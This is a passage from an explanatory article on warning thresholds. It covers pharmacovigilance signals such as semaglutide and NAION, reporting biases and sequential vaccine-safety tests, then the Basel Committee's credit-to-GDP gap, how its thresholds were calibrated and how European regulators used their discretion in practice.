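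They went back through the hospital's records. Hathaway and colleagues (2024) published the results that July in *Risk of Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy in Patients Prescribed Semaglutide*. Patients with diabetes who were prescribed semaglutide developed NAION at about four times the rate of those on other diabetes drugs. Among overweight patients, the rate was more than seven times as high. These were patients of a specialist eye hospital and there were few cases, so the true increase could have been much lower.

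Denmark's national health registers avoid the first of these problems. In December 2024, a study of 424,152 Danes with type 2 diabetes found roughly double the risk among semaglutide users, and the Danish Medicines Agency asked the EU's safety committee to investigate. The committee began its review in January 2025 and concluded on 6 June that NAION is a very rare side effect, affecting up to one user in 10,000. It recommended adding NAION to the label and estimated about one extra case for every 10,000 adults with diabetes treated for a year.

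The review took about five months, close to the usual timetable. But by the time it ended, nearly two years had passed since the three patients in Boston, and more than seven since the EU first authorised semaglutide. Most of the delay came before the committee was involved, while researchers gathered enough cases to tell a rare side effect from a complication of diabetes. Semaglutide and NAION do not appear among the 60 signals that the EMA lists for 2025. The committee also settles safety questions through periodic reports and other procedures, so the yearly signal counts understate its work.

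The committee can move faster when the harm is acute. In May 2025, after reports of serious illness in older people given a live chikungunya vaccine, it temporarily barred the vaccine for anyone aged 65 or over while a referral went ahead. In July it lifted the age limit and recommended the vaccine only for people at significant risk of infection. The restriction took effect before the committee knew how large the risk was, and was easy to reverse.

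### Three ways in which reports mislead

Reviewers have to account for how reports arise. The examples below use the invented drug from the previous section, for which 12 of 200 reports (6%) describe liver injury, compared with 1.5% of reports for other drugs.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that 94% of adverse reactions went unreported in the typical study. If doctors neglect all reactions to all drugs equally, each reaction's share of a drug's reports stays the same, but a reaction's share falls if they neglect it more than others. Suppose many of the drug's users drink heavily, and doctors blame alcohol for 8 of the 12 injuries and don't report them. That leaves 4 injury reports among 192, or 2.1%. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.4, and none of the rules in the previous section would flag the drug.

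Reporting habits also change over time. European patients sent 28% fewer reports through regulators and companies in 2024, and the number fell by another 11% in 2025. A fall of that size is due more to changes in people's willingness to report than to changes in the safety of medicines.

*Publicity*, by contrast, raises the ratio. Suppose the drug has 3 reports of liver injury among 200, the same share as other drugs. A television programme then suggests that it damages the liver, and ten patients who had liver trouble in earlier years send in reports. Now there are 13 among 210, or 6.2%, and the ratio has jumped to 4.1 although nobody new has fallen ill. A reviewer can partly correct for this by counting only the reports that arrived before the programme. This problem also made the Danish registers valuable for semaglutide, since they record a diagnosis of NAION whether or not anyone suspects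 a drug.

In *masking*, one product's many reports of a reaction raise the baseline and hide the same reaction in another drug. Suppose a second drug has 5,000 reports, of which 3,000 concern liver injury. Adding them to the baseline raises the share for "all other drugs" from 1.5% to 4.3%. The first drug still has 12 liver injury reports among 200, but its ratio falls to 1.4. Leaving the second drug out of the baseline brings the ratio back to 4.

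Analysts can do that easily once they know which product to leave out. Mass vaccination against COVID-19 raised the same concern on a large scale because it led to a very large number of reports about a few products. A joint working group of the EMA and national regulators lists an assessment of this masking effect among its completed projects.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Regulators test many of the same drug-event pairs every month as new reports arrive, and each test is another chance for random variation to push a pair over the threshold. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single look has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm after five looks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The chance grows more slowly than it would with fresh data each time,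 because each look includes all the earlier data, but anyone who keeps testing for long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

False alarms are tolerable in a screen of voluntary reports, since a flag only leads someone to read the reports. They matter more when an alarm could halt a vaccination campaign. *Sequential tests* set a higher threshold at each look than a single test would, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at a chosen level, often 5%.

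The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It compares how well two explanations fit the data, for example that a vaccine leaves the risk unchanged or that it doubles it. The user has to choose the second explanation in advance, and the test can be slow if the true increase is quite different. Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) removed that choice in *A Maximized Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* by using whichever increase in risk fits the data best at the time.

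Let *c* be the number of cases observed after vaccination and *μ* the number expected if the vaccine had no effect. When *c* is larger than *μ*, the test statistic is

*c* ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*),

and otherwise it is 0. If surveillance is to end once ten cases would be expected by chance, an alarm requires a value of about 3.47. Suppose doctors have given enough doses for 2 cases to be expected, and 6 have occurred. The statistic is 6 ln 3 − 4, or 2.59, so there is no alarm. With a seventh case it rises to 3.77, and there is one.

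The next table compares the number of cases needed for an alarm under this test and under an ordinary 5% test run only once.

| Cases expected so far | One ordinary test | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 8 | 14 | 17 |

In these examples, continuous monitoring needs one to three extra cases before it signals, so the warning comes somewhat later when the harm is real. The test also needs a value for *μ*, which is the number of doses multiplied by the usual rate of the illness. Voluntary reports supply neither the number of doses nor the usual rate, so this method suits health systems that record both vaccinations and diagnoses.

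The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health systems that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has such records. Klein and colleagues (2021) used them in *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, which covers 11.8 million doses given between December 2020 and June 2021. Every week they compared the rates of 23 serious conditions in people 1 to 21 days after a dose with those in people 22 to 42 days after one. Their sequential method differed from Kulldorff's and used a fixed threshold. An alarm required a *p*-value below 0.0048, instead of the usual 0.05, to account for the repeated weekly tests.

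None of the 23 conditions crossed the threshold, even though the vaccines did cause some cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), mainly in young men and usually within days of the second dose. Klein and colleagues also looked separately at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week after a dose. They found nearly ten times the comparison rate of myocarditis and the related condition pericarditis, or about six extra cases per million doses. The main analysis had combined all ages and three weeks of follow-up, which diluted this excess to below the threshold. Doctors' reports of chest pain in young men had already led researchers to look at that group.

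## How did bank regulators arrive at the credit-gap thresholds?

The Basel Committee chose its thresholds for the credit-to-GDP gap from the record of 24 crises in 20 countries between 1987 and 2008. Because banking crises are rare, it had far fewer cases to work with than the EMA, which could test its statistical rule by comparing flags with hundreds of side effects added to medicines' labels within four years.

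Responding to a crossed threshold also demands more than reading a file of reports. When the gap is wide, regulators consider making every bank with loans in the country hold extra capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The aim is for banks to enter a downturn with enough capital to keep lending. The Basel Committee treats any slowing of the boom as a side benefit. Banks get up to a year to raise the money, so a warning six months before a crisis comes too late.

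### From alarm signals to a credit gap

In 1999 the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart published a study of banking and currency crises that used economic statistics as alarms. Under each rule, an alarm goes on when a statistic passes a threshold, and the alarm is correct if a crisis follows within a set period. Researchers can compare rules by their *noise-to-signal ratio*, the share of calm periods that a rule flags divided by the share of crises that it flags.

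A lower ratio is better, but minimizing it leads to rules that rarely trigger. In the invented example of AI product-quarters, the looser rule has a ratio of 0.056 (5% divided by 90%). The stricter rule has a ratio of 0.017 (1% divided by 60%), even though it missed four in ten problems.

Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, gave extra weight to catching crises because they judged a missed crisis worse than a false alarm. In their account, rising property and share prices during a boom make loans look safe, easy loans push prices higher still, and the imbalance can grow for years before anything goes wrong. One year's growth in lending captures little of this, so they measured how far the ratio of private credit to GDP had climbed above its long-run trend, and did the same for share prices and the exchange rate. They calculated each year's trend only from data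 up to that year, because a regulator at the time would not have had later data.

Their data covered 34 countries from 1960 to 1999, with 40 banking crises. The table gives their results when a warning counts as correct if a crisis came within three years.

| Condition for a warning | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Credit 4 points above trend, and share prices 40% above | 60% | 0.06 |
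| Credit 4 points above, and either share prices 40% or the exchange rate 9% above | 70% | 0.08 |
| Credit 4 points above, share prices 40% above and the exchange rate 4% above | 33% | 0.03 |

In the 21 industrial countries, the rule in the first row did even better. It predicted 63% of crises with a ratio of 0.04, so it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of calm years. But 60% of its warnings were false, because calm years far outnumbered the 16 crises.

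Borio and Lowe chose and tested their thresholds on the same crises, which they listed among the weaknesses of their work. The financial crisis that began in 2007 allowed a test on new data. In a follow-up paper, *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Drehmann (2009) found that the indicators had been "fairly successful" in signalling trouble in several of the banking systems then in distress, including the United States'.

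By 2010 a task force of the Basel Committee was turning the idea into a rule for capital. The Committee drew on a comparison of indicators by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks that hosts the Committee. The credit-to-GDP gap performed best. Bank profits gave a good signal in the United States and the United Kingdom before 2007 but did poorly in most other cases. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, would have indicated more danger around the mild US recession of 2001 than in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Property and share prices rose above trend in booms but fell back well before banks got into difficulty, so a rule based on them would have released the capital too early.

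The Committee's guide uses the credit gap alone, without Borio and Lowe's condition on share prices. Combinations of indicators give more precise signals, according to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014). But many countries lack the data for them, and a single indicator is easier to explain to banks and the public.

### Calculating the gap

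The calculation starts with all the debt of households and non-financial companies, whoever lent them the money. The Basel Committee chose this broad definition because banks can suffer from a credit boom that others financed, and because a narrower one would encourage lending to move outside the banks. It left out government debt because that tends to rise in bad times and fall in good ones, which would obscure the credit cycle. In the first quarter of 2006, private credit in the UK was £1,708 billion and annual GDP was £1,271 billion, so the ratio of credit to GDP was 134.3%.

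The next step is the trend. A plain average would be a poor baseline, since credit grows faster than GDP for decades in most countries as their financial systems develop. The Committee uses the *Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through an uneven series. If *r* is the ratio in each quarter and *τ* the trend, the filter finds the line that makes this total as small as possible:

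Σ(*r*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data. The second grows when the trend bends, because it adds up the changes in the line's slope from one quarter to the next. The *smoothing parameter* *λ* (lambda) sets how much weight the second sum gets. The trend would follow the data exactly if λ were zero, and would be a straight line if λ were very high.

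Economists set *λ* at 1,600 for quarterly data on ordinary business cycles. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and a common rule of thumb multiplies *λ* by the fourth power of that ratio, which gives 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600. The Committee rounded this to 400,000. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis add that this value also gave the best forecasts of past crises, so it was chosen partly with hindsight.

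The filter is *one-sided*, meaning it calculates each quarter's trend only from data up to that quarter. To find the trend for early 2006, an analyst runs the filter on the series up to that point and keeps the last value of the trend line. The analyst then adds the next quarter's data and runs the filter again. The UK's trend for early 2006 was 128.1%, so its gap (the ratio minus the trend) was 6.2 percentage points.

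The last step turns the gap into a *buffer guide*, the suggested extra capital as a percentage of a bank's assets, weighted for risk. The guide is zero for gaps up to 2 points and 2.5% for gaps of 10 points or more. It rises in a straight line between the two, and the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula as 0.3125 × gap − 0.625. The result for the UK in early 2006 is 1.3%, so a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed about £1.3 billion of extra capital.

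| Quarter (UK) | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | 102.8 | 110.1 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| 2007 Q1 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

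The Committee dates the UK's crisis to the third quarter of 2007, three years after the first crossing. If regulators had followed the guide exactly, with statistics taking one quarter to arrive and banks getting a full year's notice, the requirement in force when the crisis began would have been 2.4%, based on the gap in the second quarter of 2006. That is almost the maximum, but only because the gap had jumped by 3.5 points in that quarter. If the crisis had begun three months earlier, the requirement would have been 1.3%.

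The last row shows why regulators cannot also use the gap to decide when to release the capital. The gap was still widening six quarters into the crisis, when banks most needed to use the buffer. It widened partly because GDP was shrinking, which accounted for more than half of the ratio's rise from 164.5% at the end of 2008 to 170.7% in the second quarter of 2009. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that credit spreads are a better guide to when to release the capital, because they jump as soon as banks are in distress.

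### Why 2 and 10 points

The Basel Committee set three criteria for the thresholds. The lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it at least two to three years before a crisis, so that banks could have a year's notice and then build up capital gradually. It also had to be high enough that banks needed no extra capital in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the guide to reach its maximum before major crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s and America's in 2007.

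The Committee then looked at the gap in the five years before each of the 24 crises. It classed nine of them as very severe, and among these the UK's crisis largely determined both thresholds. The UK's gap stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points in the third year before its crisis. The other eight countries all had gaps of more than 6 points at that stage, so a lower threshold of 6 would have given them just as long a warning. Borio and Lowe's threshold of 4 would have given the UK two years' warning instead of three. The UK's gap peaked at 10.9 points before the crisis, so it would have fallen just short of an upper threshold of 11.

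One country's experience is weak evidence for a worldwide standard, but the Committee also ran a formal statistical analysis, in which thresholds of 2 and 10 gave a robust balance between missed crises and false alarms. The Committee found no sign that richer and poorer countries need different thresholds, though with so few crises it could have detected only a large difference.

The thresholds are in percentage points of GDP, so they are looser for countries with little private credit. A 2-point gap means that credit is 5% above trend where the trend is 40% of GDP, but only 1% above trend where it is 200%.

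### The record before 24 crises

The next table shows how many crises had an average gap of more than 2 points in the third year before they began, which is roughly how early the Committee wanted a warning.

| Type of crisis | Crises | Early warning | Without early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | None |
| Other domestic | 9 | 7 | New Zealand 1987, South Africa 1989 |
| Caused by exposure to other countries | 6 | 2 | Switzerland 2007, Germany 2007, Belgium 2008, Japan 2008 |

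Eighteen of the 24 crises had an early warning, including all of the worst ones. That is a strong result for a single statistic, but the Committee chose the thresholds after seeing this record, so they were bound to fit these crises well. Nine of the 24 began in 2007 or 2008, so the calibration now included the crisis that Borio and Drehmann had used as a fresh test.

The yearly averages show several different kinds of failure.

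| Crisis | Third year before | Second year before | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland 2008 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 53.2 |
| United Kingdom 2007 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Japan 1992 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| South Africa 1989 | −1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Belgium 2008 | −2.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| Germany 2007 | −7.4 | −7.6 | −11.2 |
| Japan 2008 | −9.6 | −7.8 | −6.3 |

The credit gap completely missed the crises in Germany in 2007 and Japan in 2008. Credit in both countries was far below trend, and no plausible threshold would have caught them, because their banks' losses came from abroad. The Basel rules deal with part of this problem by basing each bank's requirement on where its borrowers are. For example, a German bank with 70% of its loans in Germany and 30% in the United States would have had a requirement of 0.75% in the year before the crisis, because the guide was zero for Germany and 2.5% for the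 United States. That is some protection, but far less than an American bank would have had.

Belgium's credit gap narrowly missed being counted as an early warning. It passed 2 points two years before the crisis, at the short end of the two to three years' notice that the Committee wanted.

Japan's crisis of 1992 counts as a success in the Committee's analysis because the gap was above 10 points three years earlier. But the gap had shrunk to between 0.6 and 5 points in the final year. A regulator who followed the guide down as well as up would have cut the requirement from 2.5% to less than 1% shortly before the banks needed the capital. The same would have happened in France, where the average gap fell from 5.8 points to below zero in the two years before the crisis of 1994.

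A table of crises can show misses, but finding false alarms requires checking the calm years. The Committee reports that the gap was mostly below 2 points in normal times, and gives Germany in the late 1990s as an exception. The guide would have indicated a need for extra capital there, but no full crisis followed, although German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards. Whether that was a false alarm depends on how severe banking trouble must be to count as a crisis, and such decisions can change the number of misses and false alarms. Borio and Lowe added the banking troubles of the early 1990s in the United States and the United Kingdom to an existing list of crises, and the Basel Committee also used some judgement in compiling its own list.

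### How well the gap predicts

The noise-to-signal ratio describes a rule at one threshold. To compare indicators across all thresholds, researchers use a method that engineers developed for radar in the Second World War. They start with a threshold so high that nothing crosses it, then lower it in steps, plotting the share of crises caught against the share of calm periods wrongly flagged at each step. This produces the *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic), which the *area under the curve* summarizes in one number. The area is the chance that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen quarter that preceded a crisis than in a randomly chosen calm quarter. A useless indicator scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and a perfect one scores 1.

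Drehmann and Tsatsaronis used this measure to compare six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The credit-to-GDP gap scored best for crises two to five years away. The debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, scored best for nearer crises. Growth in GDP, credit and property prices all did worse, as did a measure of banks' reliance on less stable funding. Both economists worked at the BIS, whose researchers had made the case for the gap, but other researchers had also confirmed that it was useful.

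The ranking of indicators by area under the curve doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. But the measure gives thresholds that no regulator would choose the same weight as the others, so a high score does not show that 2 points is the right place to start.

### Does it matter that the trend changes with hindsight?

When new data arrive, the filter recalculates the whole trend, including past years. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that in the United States, later revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from the filter's unreliable estimate at the end of the series, and much less from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. Regulators always have to rely on that end-of-series estimate, so on this evidence, a regulator who saw a gap of 5 points could not be confident that credit was 5 points too high, or even too high at all.

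Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the gap only has to predict crises. They recalculated it with later data included, as if regulators had known the future path of credit, and this version predicted crises worse at every horizon of a year or more. The UK's experience may explain why. Credit there kept rising, reaching 171% of GDP in 2009, so a trend calculated with the later data would probably be higher through 2006, making that year's gap smaller.

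This reply answers the objection as far as early warning is concerned. But its concession that the gap doesn't measure how much credit is excessive weakens the case for a guide that rises by exactly 0.3125% of capital for each point of the gap.

### Is the filter needed at all?

The economist James Hamilton has argued that the Hodrick-Prescott filter can create cycles that are not in the data. He proposed instead measuring how far a series is from the value predicted from its values some years earlier. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman accepted that the filter can produce "spurious dynamics", but found that the several replacements they tested also had problems.

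Lof and Jylhä (2019) showed in *Mind the Basel Gap* that the filter's output is nearly equivalent to a much simpler measure, the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the past 16 quarters. The UK's figures fit this well. Between the first quarter of 2003 and the third quarter of 2007, the gap rose by 15.4 points, from −1.4 to 14.0, and the four-year change in the ratio rose by 17.1 points, from 14.3 to 31.4. A rule based on the simple change would need its own thresholds because the two measures are at different levels. But they give a regulator much the same information, so the dispute over the filter may matter less for prediction than it first appears. A central bank could explain its warning by saying how much debt had risen relative to GDP over four years, without mentioning a filter.

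Both measures work poorly in a very long boom. In the UK, the trend rose by 0.3 points a quarter in 1999 and by more than 2 points a quarter in early 2009, because the boom had become part of the baseline. The water meter check in the first section failed in the same way when the owner compared each month with the one before. A high *λ* slows this effect but does not stop it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite the Netherlands, where the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 but the crisis came only in 2008. In the Basel Committee's table, however, the Dutch gap stayed above 8 points in all five years before the crisis, probably because the Committee's Dutch series covered bank lending, whereas the later article used total credit where it was available.

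### Would the guide raise capital in a recession?

Repullo and Saurina argued in 2011 that the gap tends to widen when GDP growth is weak, so a countercyclical buffer based on it would do the opposite of what is intended, making banks raise capital in recessions and letting them run it down in good times.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis checked this in 53 countries from 1980 to 2013 and found only a weak negative correlation, −0.08, between the gap and GDP growth. It came mainly from periods in which the guide would have made no difference, either because the gap was below 2 points or because a crisis had just struck and regulators would have released the capital. Without those periods, the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also argue that the buffer is meant to protect banks from the slower cycle of credit and property prices, not to manage ordinary recessions.

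Although the average is near zero, the two economists accept that the guide would have risen in some recessions. They add that the damage would be limited even then, because raising capital requirements by one percentage point seems to lower GDP by only 0.1% to 0.2%. Regulators also have simple ways to prevent such increases. The Bundesbank says that Germany's version of the guide keeps the previous quarter's value whenever GDP is lower than a year earlier. Another proposal replaces current GDP with a five-year average. This reduces false signals in recessions, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that it also makes the gap slightly worse at predicting crises.

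### Countries with short cycles or short records

A *λ* of 400,000 suits a country whose credit cycles last for decades. Where cycles are shorter, the trend adjusts too slowly. In *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, Wezel (2019) examined how well buffers based on the gap covered bank losses in European Union countries beyond those that an ordinary downturn would cause. In countries with short cycles or small financial systems, the gap worked best with a low *λ* and an adjustment for the normal growth of credit in a developing economy.

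Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the gap also predicted crises in emerging economies, but less well than in rich countries, and that it was barely better than a coin toss more than three years ahead. They had data on at most ten crises in emerging economies, so the weaker results could be partly due to chance.

Many of these countries also have short records, and the starting date can distort the trend for years. To measure this, the two economists generated 100 artificial credit series and calculated each gap twice, the second time leaving out the first five years of data. Ten years later, the two versions typically differed by less than half a point, but in some series they differed by 4 points or more. The differences were largest when the shorter record began near the top or bottom of a credit cycle, as records did in the former communist economies in the 1990s. The effect on the buffer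 guide is smaller, because the guide stays the same when the gap moves below 2 points or above 10. Their results support the rule of thumb that a country needs at least ten years of data before using the gap.

### The guidance in 2026

The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (January 2026) restated the rules in a consolidated set of guidelines. The gap is still the common reference measure, and regulators must still publish it regularly. The Committee again warns that the gap does not always work well in every country, and repeats that it need not play a dominant part in decisions.

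The 2010 version justified using the gap partly by its "demonstrated usefulness in many jurisdictions" as an indicator of growing risk. The new version omits that phrase and mentions only the gap's close link to the purpose of the buffer. The omission may be just an edit for length, since the Committee shortened many other passages. The new text refers readers to the 2010 technical annex, which covers 24 crises, for the method and the reasons behind it.

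Later crises may not settle the matter either. If banks build up capital whenever the gap is wide, some booms should end without a crisis, and each will look like a false alarm in the data. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that a weaker statistical link between the gap and crises would then be a sign of success. It would also be hard to tell whether the link had weakened for that reason or because the indicator had stopped working.

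## Did crossing the credit-gap threshold make regulators act?

Crossing the threshold mostly did not make regulators act. Many European regulators raised capital requirements while their credit gap was far below zero, and some did little or nothing when it passed the 2-point threshold. The rules allowed both, because the Basel Committee required regulators to consider the credit gap and explain their decisions, but let each country decide whether to act.

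### Guided discretion

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, uses the term *guided discretion* for how regulators should set buffer rates (ESRB, 2014). They must calculate the buffer guide from the credit gap every quarter and publish it, but they may set a different rate.

Under EU law, each country names an authority, usually its central bank or financial regulator. Every quarter, that authority calculates the guide, assesses the risks and decides whether to change the rate, normally in steps of 0.25 percentage points. It then publishes the rate, the credit-to-GDP ratio, the gap, the guide and its reasons. The Basel Committee also recommends a decision at least every quarter, but a public comment only once a year unless the outlook changes.

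Denmark's Systemic Risk Council says in *The countercyclical capital buffer* that the authorities must consider whether to activate the buffer when the guide is above zero. In the terms of the first section, 2 points is therefore a threshold for review, even though the guide attached to it looks like a threshold for action.

An increase normally takes effect a year after the announcement, and EU regulators may give banks less time only in exceptional circumstances. A cut takes effect at once, and the regulator then gives a non-binding estimate of how long it expects to leave the rate unchanged.

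The notice period comes on top of a delay in the data. Babić and Fahr (2019), in *Shelter from the storm*, a review for the European Central Bank (ECB), note that the latest credit gap is usually two quarters old when regulators decide. Slovakia raised its rate in the third quarter of 2018 based on the first-quarter gap, and banks had until the third quarter of 2019 to comply. Those 18 months would use up half of a three-year warning. Germany acted too late for its buffer to take effect. It announced a rate of 0.25% in the second quarter of 2019 and cancelled it in March 2020, before banks had to meet it.

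Regulators have largely kept to the procedure. The ESRB (2024) graded 30 national authorities and the ECB on how well they followed its recommendation between 2017 and 2022, and found 28 fully compliant and three largely compliant. All but one calculated the standard gap every quarter. However, the assessors were grading their peers, though not their own authorities. High marks were also easy to earn, because an authority could ignore the guide and still comply if it explained why.

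### What regulators did

In 2018, five euro-area countries announced higher buffer rates. Only two of them had a credit gap above 2 points.

| Country | Change in rate | Credit gap | Buffer guide | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 to 0.25% | 3.8 | 0.5% | Risks rising gradually |
| Slovakia | 1.25% to 1.5% | 3.9 | 0.75% | Credit cycle still expanding |
| Luxembourg | 0 to 0.25% | Slightly negative | 0 | Credit growing faster |
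| Lithuania | 0.5% to 1% | Below 2 | 0 | Standing policy of about 1% in normal conditions |
| Ireland | 0 to 1% | Far below zero | 0 | Large credit cycles in the past |

The guides come from Babić and Fahr. Before rounding, the formula gives just under 0.6% for both France and Slovakia, but Slovakia ended up with a rate six times as high as France's. Ireland's guide was zero, but it raised its rate from zero to 1% in one step.

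*The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020), a wider survey of 33 advanced economies for Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, also found that buffer rates matched the guide in relatively few cases. By the end of 2019, 15 of the 33 had announced a positive rate, and eight of those had announced 2% or more. Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania and the United Kingdom had all set positive rates when their credit gaps were large and negative. The Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Hong Kong and Sweden had at some point set rates below the guide. Rates matched the guide mostly when a country was just starting to build its buffer, and even then the guide was not the main reason the authorities gave.

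Sometimes a crossing produced no buffer. Belgium and Finland each had a guide above zero at some point between 2014 and 2018, but neither announced a buffer in those years. Such cases are few because the gap seldom reached the threshold. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* covers the EU countries, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. In three-quarters of its quarterly observations, the gap was about −5 points or lower, and the median was about −17. A regulator who followed the guide would have kept the buffer at zero nearly all the time.

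Döme and Sigmund then tested whether rates rose when the guide did. If regulators had followed it exactly, each extra percentage point in the guide would have meant an extra point in the actual rate two quarters later. The estimated effect was −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. The guide accounted for about 1% of the variation in rates. Allowing a year's delay instead of six months made no difference.

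This is good evidence that regulators did not apply the formula, but weaker evidence about how they respond to a crossing, because the estimate depends on the minority of countries where the guide moved. The pandemic also distorts the comparison, since GDP fell just as regulators cut their buffers. But even at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, the rates in force were only loosely related to the gaps.

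Döme and Sigmund calculate that following the guide would have required EU banks to hold an extra €287 billion at the end of 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion on supporting financial institutions, but the extra capital might not have covered that amount because €287 billion is an upper limit. It assumes that banks had no spare capital to count towards the buffer and that the requirement would not have slowed their lending. With a year's notice, banks would not have had to meet the end-2006 rates until the end of 2007.

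The total also does not show which countries' banks would have held the capital. German banks would have held extra capital only against foreign loans, and a surplus in Spanish banks could not have absorbed German banks' losses.

### Why regulators departed from the guide

Babić and Fahr mention *inaction bias* as a possible reason for rates below the guide. This is a tendency to put off a decision whose drawbacks come now and whose benefits come later, if ever. Banks notice a higher capital requirement immediately, but nobody can point to the crisis that it softened.

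French authorities chose the smallest possible increase, partly because the risks were uncertain and partly to spare banks with little capital above the minimum. Lithuania and Ireland raised their rates by more, but most of their banks already held enough capital, so the decision cost little. Lithuania's central bank had estimated that a half-point increase would add at most 0.07 percentage points to borrowing costs.

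Slovakia is a counterexample. It kept raising its rate although its banks had one of the thinnest margins above requirements in the EU, and its central bank treated the thin margin as a reason to act. Inaction bias may explain some of the low rates, but it cannot explain why seven countries set positive rates when the credit gap produced a guide of zero, which would have justified not doing so.

Who pays for supervision might also matter. Döme and Sigmund found that rates were about 0.4 percentage points higher in countries where banks do not help fund their supervisor, which could mean that banks influence the supervisors they fund. The result is only marginally significant, and the 28 countries studied differ in many other ways. In a further test, supervisors with some bank funding stayed closer to the guide than the others did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks simply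 hold rates down.

*Distrust of the indicator* explains more, because it can account for departures in both directions. After a long boom, the trend stays high for years, so the gap stays negative even if lending is growing quickly again. This happened in much of Europe after 2008. Regulators also had local objections. Ireland replaced GDP with a measure of national income that leaves out much of the activity of foreign multinationals. Norway excluded offshore oil and gas. Hungary raised the lower threshold from 2 points to 4 after analysing its own data and allowing for a financial system that still had room to grow.

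Other regulators built substitutes. Slovakia's "cyclogram" scores each of 13 variables from 1 to 9 relative to its own history, then averages the scores. Hong Kong calculates a guide from the credit gap and property prices, and a ceiling from loan quality and strains in lending between banks. It uses the lower of the two, so signs of stress can bring the guide down while credit is still high.

An authority that can choose among a dozen indicators can usually find one that supports what it already wanted to do. A composite indicator such as Slovakia's reduces this risk if the authority fixes the formula in advance and publishes the result every quarter. The ESRB found that most authorities monitored the additional indicators it recommends, but several did not publish all of them.

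Research has not settled which indicators regulators use. Döme and Sigmund report that neither the guide nor the variables on the ESRB's list drove decisions. They also cite Edge and Liang (2022), who found that credit growth and strong governance made a buffer increase more likely, and Herz and Keller (2023), who found that house prices and bad loans had an effect. Herz and Keller looked only at countries that had already used the buffer, which may be why their answer differs.

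*Other tools* are a poor explanation for the countries that raised their rates in 2018. Ireland and Slovakia already limited how much people could borrow, and both said the countercyclical buffer complemented those limits. Canada is a better example of a regulator using another tool instead. Its separate Domestic Stability Buffer applies only to its largest banks and does not automatically restrict their dividends if they draw on it. Counting Canada's countercyclical buffer as zero would therefore make its regulator look more passive than it was.

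### Holding a buffer without a warning

In 2020, every country in Norges Bank's survey that had a buffer, except Luxembourg, cut it in response to the pandemic, most of them to zero. Regulators acted on the visible emergency rather than the credit gap, which tends to widen when GDP falls and so would not have justified a cut. Some also worried that banks would pay out the freed capital as dividends. Slovakia waited until its main banks had decided on their dividends, and the Czech Republic cut its rate only partway, citing restrictions on dividends among its reasons.

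Most of the countries that cut their buffer rate to zero had started from a low rate, so they had little capital to release. Regulators who had waited for signs of excessive credit had understandably found few, and they could not have foreseen a virus from any measure of credit.

Many regulators have since adopted a *positive neutral* buffer, a rate above zero that applies when risks are neither low nor high. Before the pandemic, the Bank of England was already aiming for about 1% in normal times, and it raised that to about 2% in December 2019. Lithuania chose 1% because its banks' losses in past downturns had averaged 1% of their risk-weighted assets. That calculation estimates how much capital banks would lose in a bad year, without predicting when one will come.

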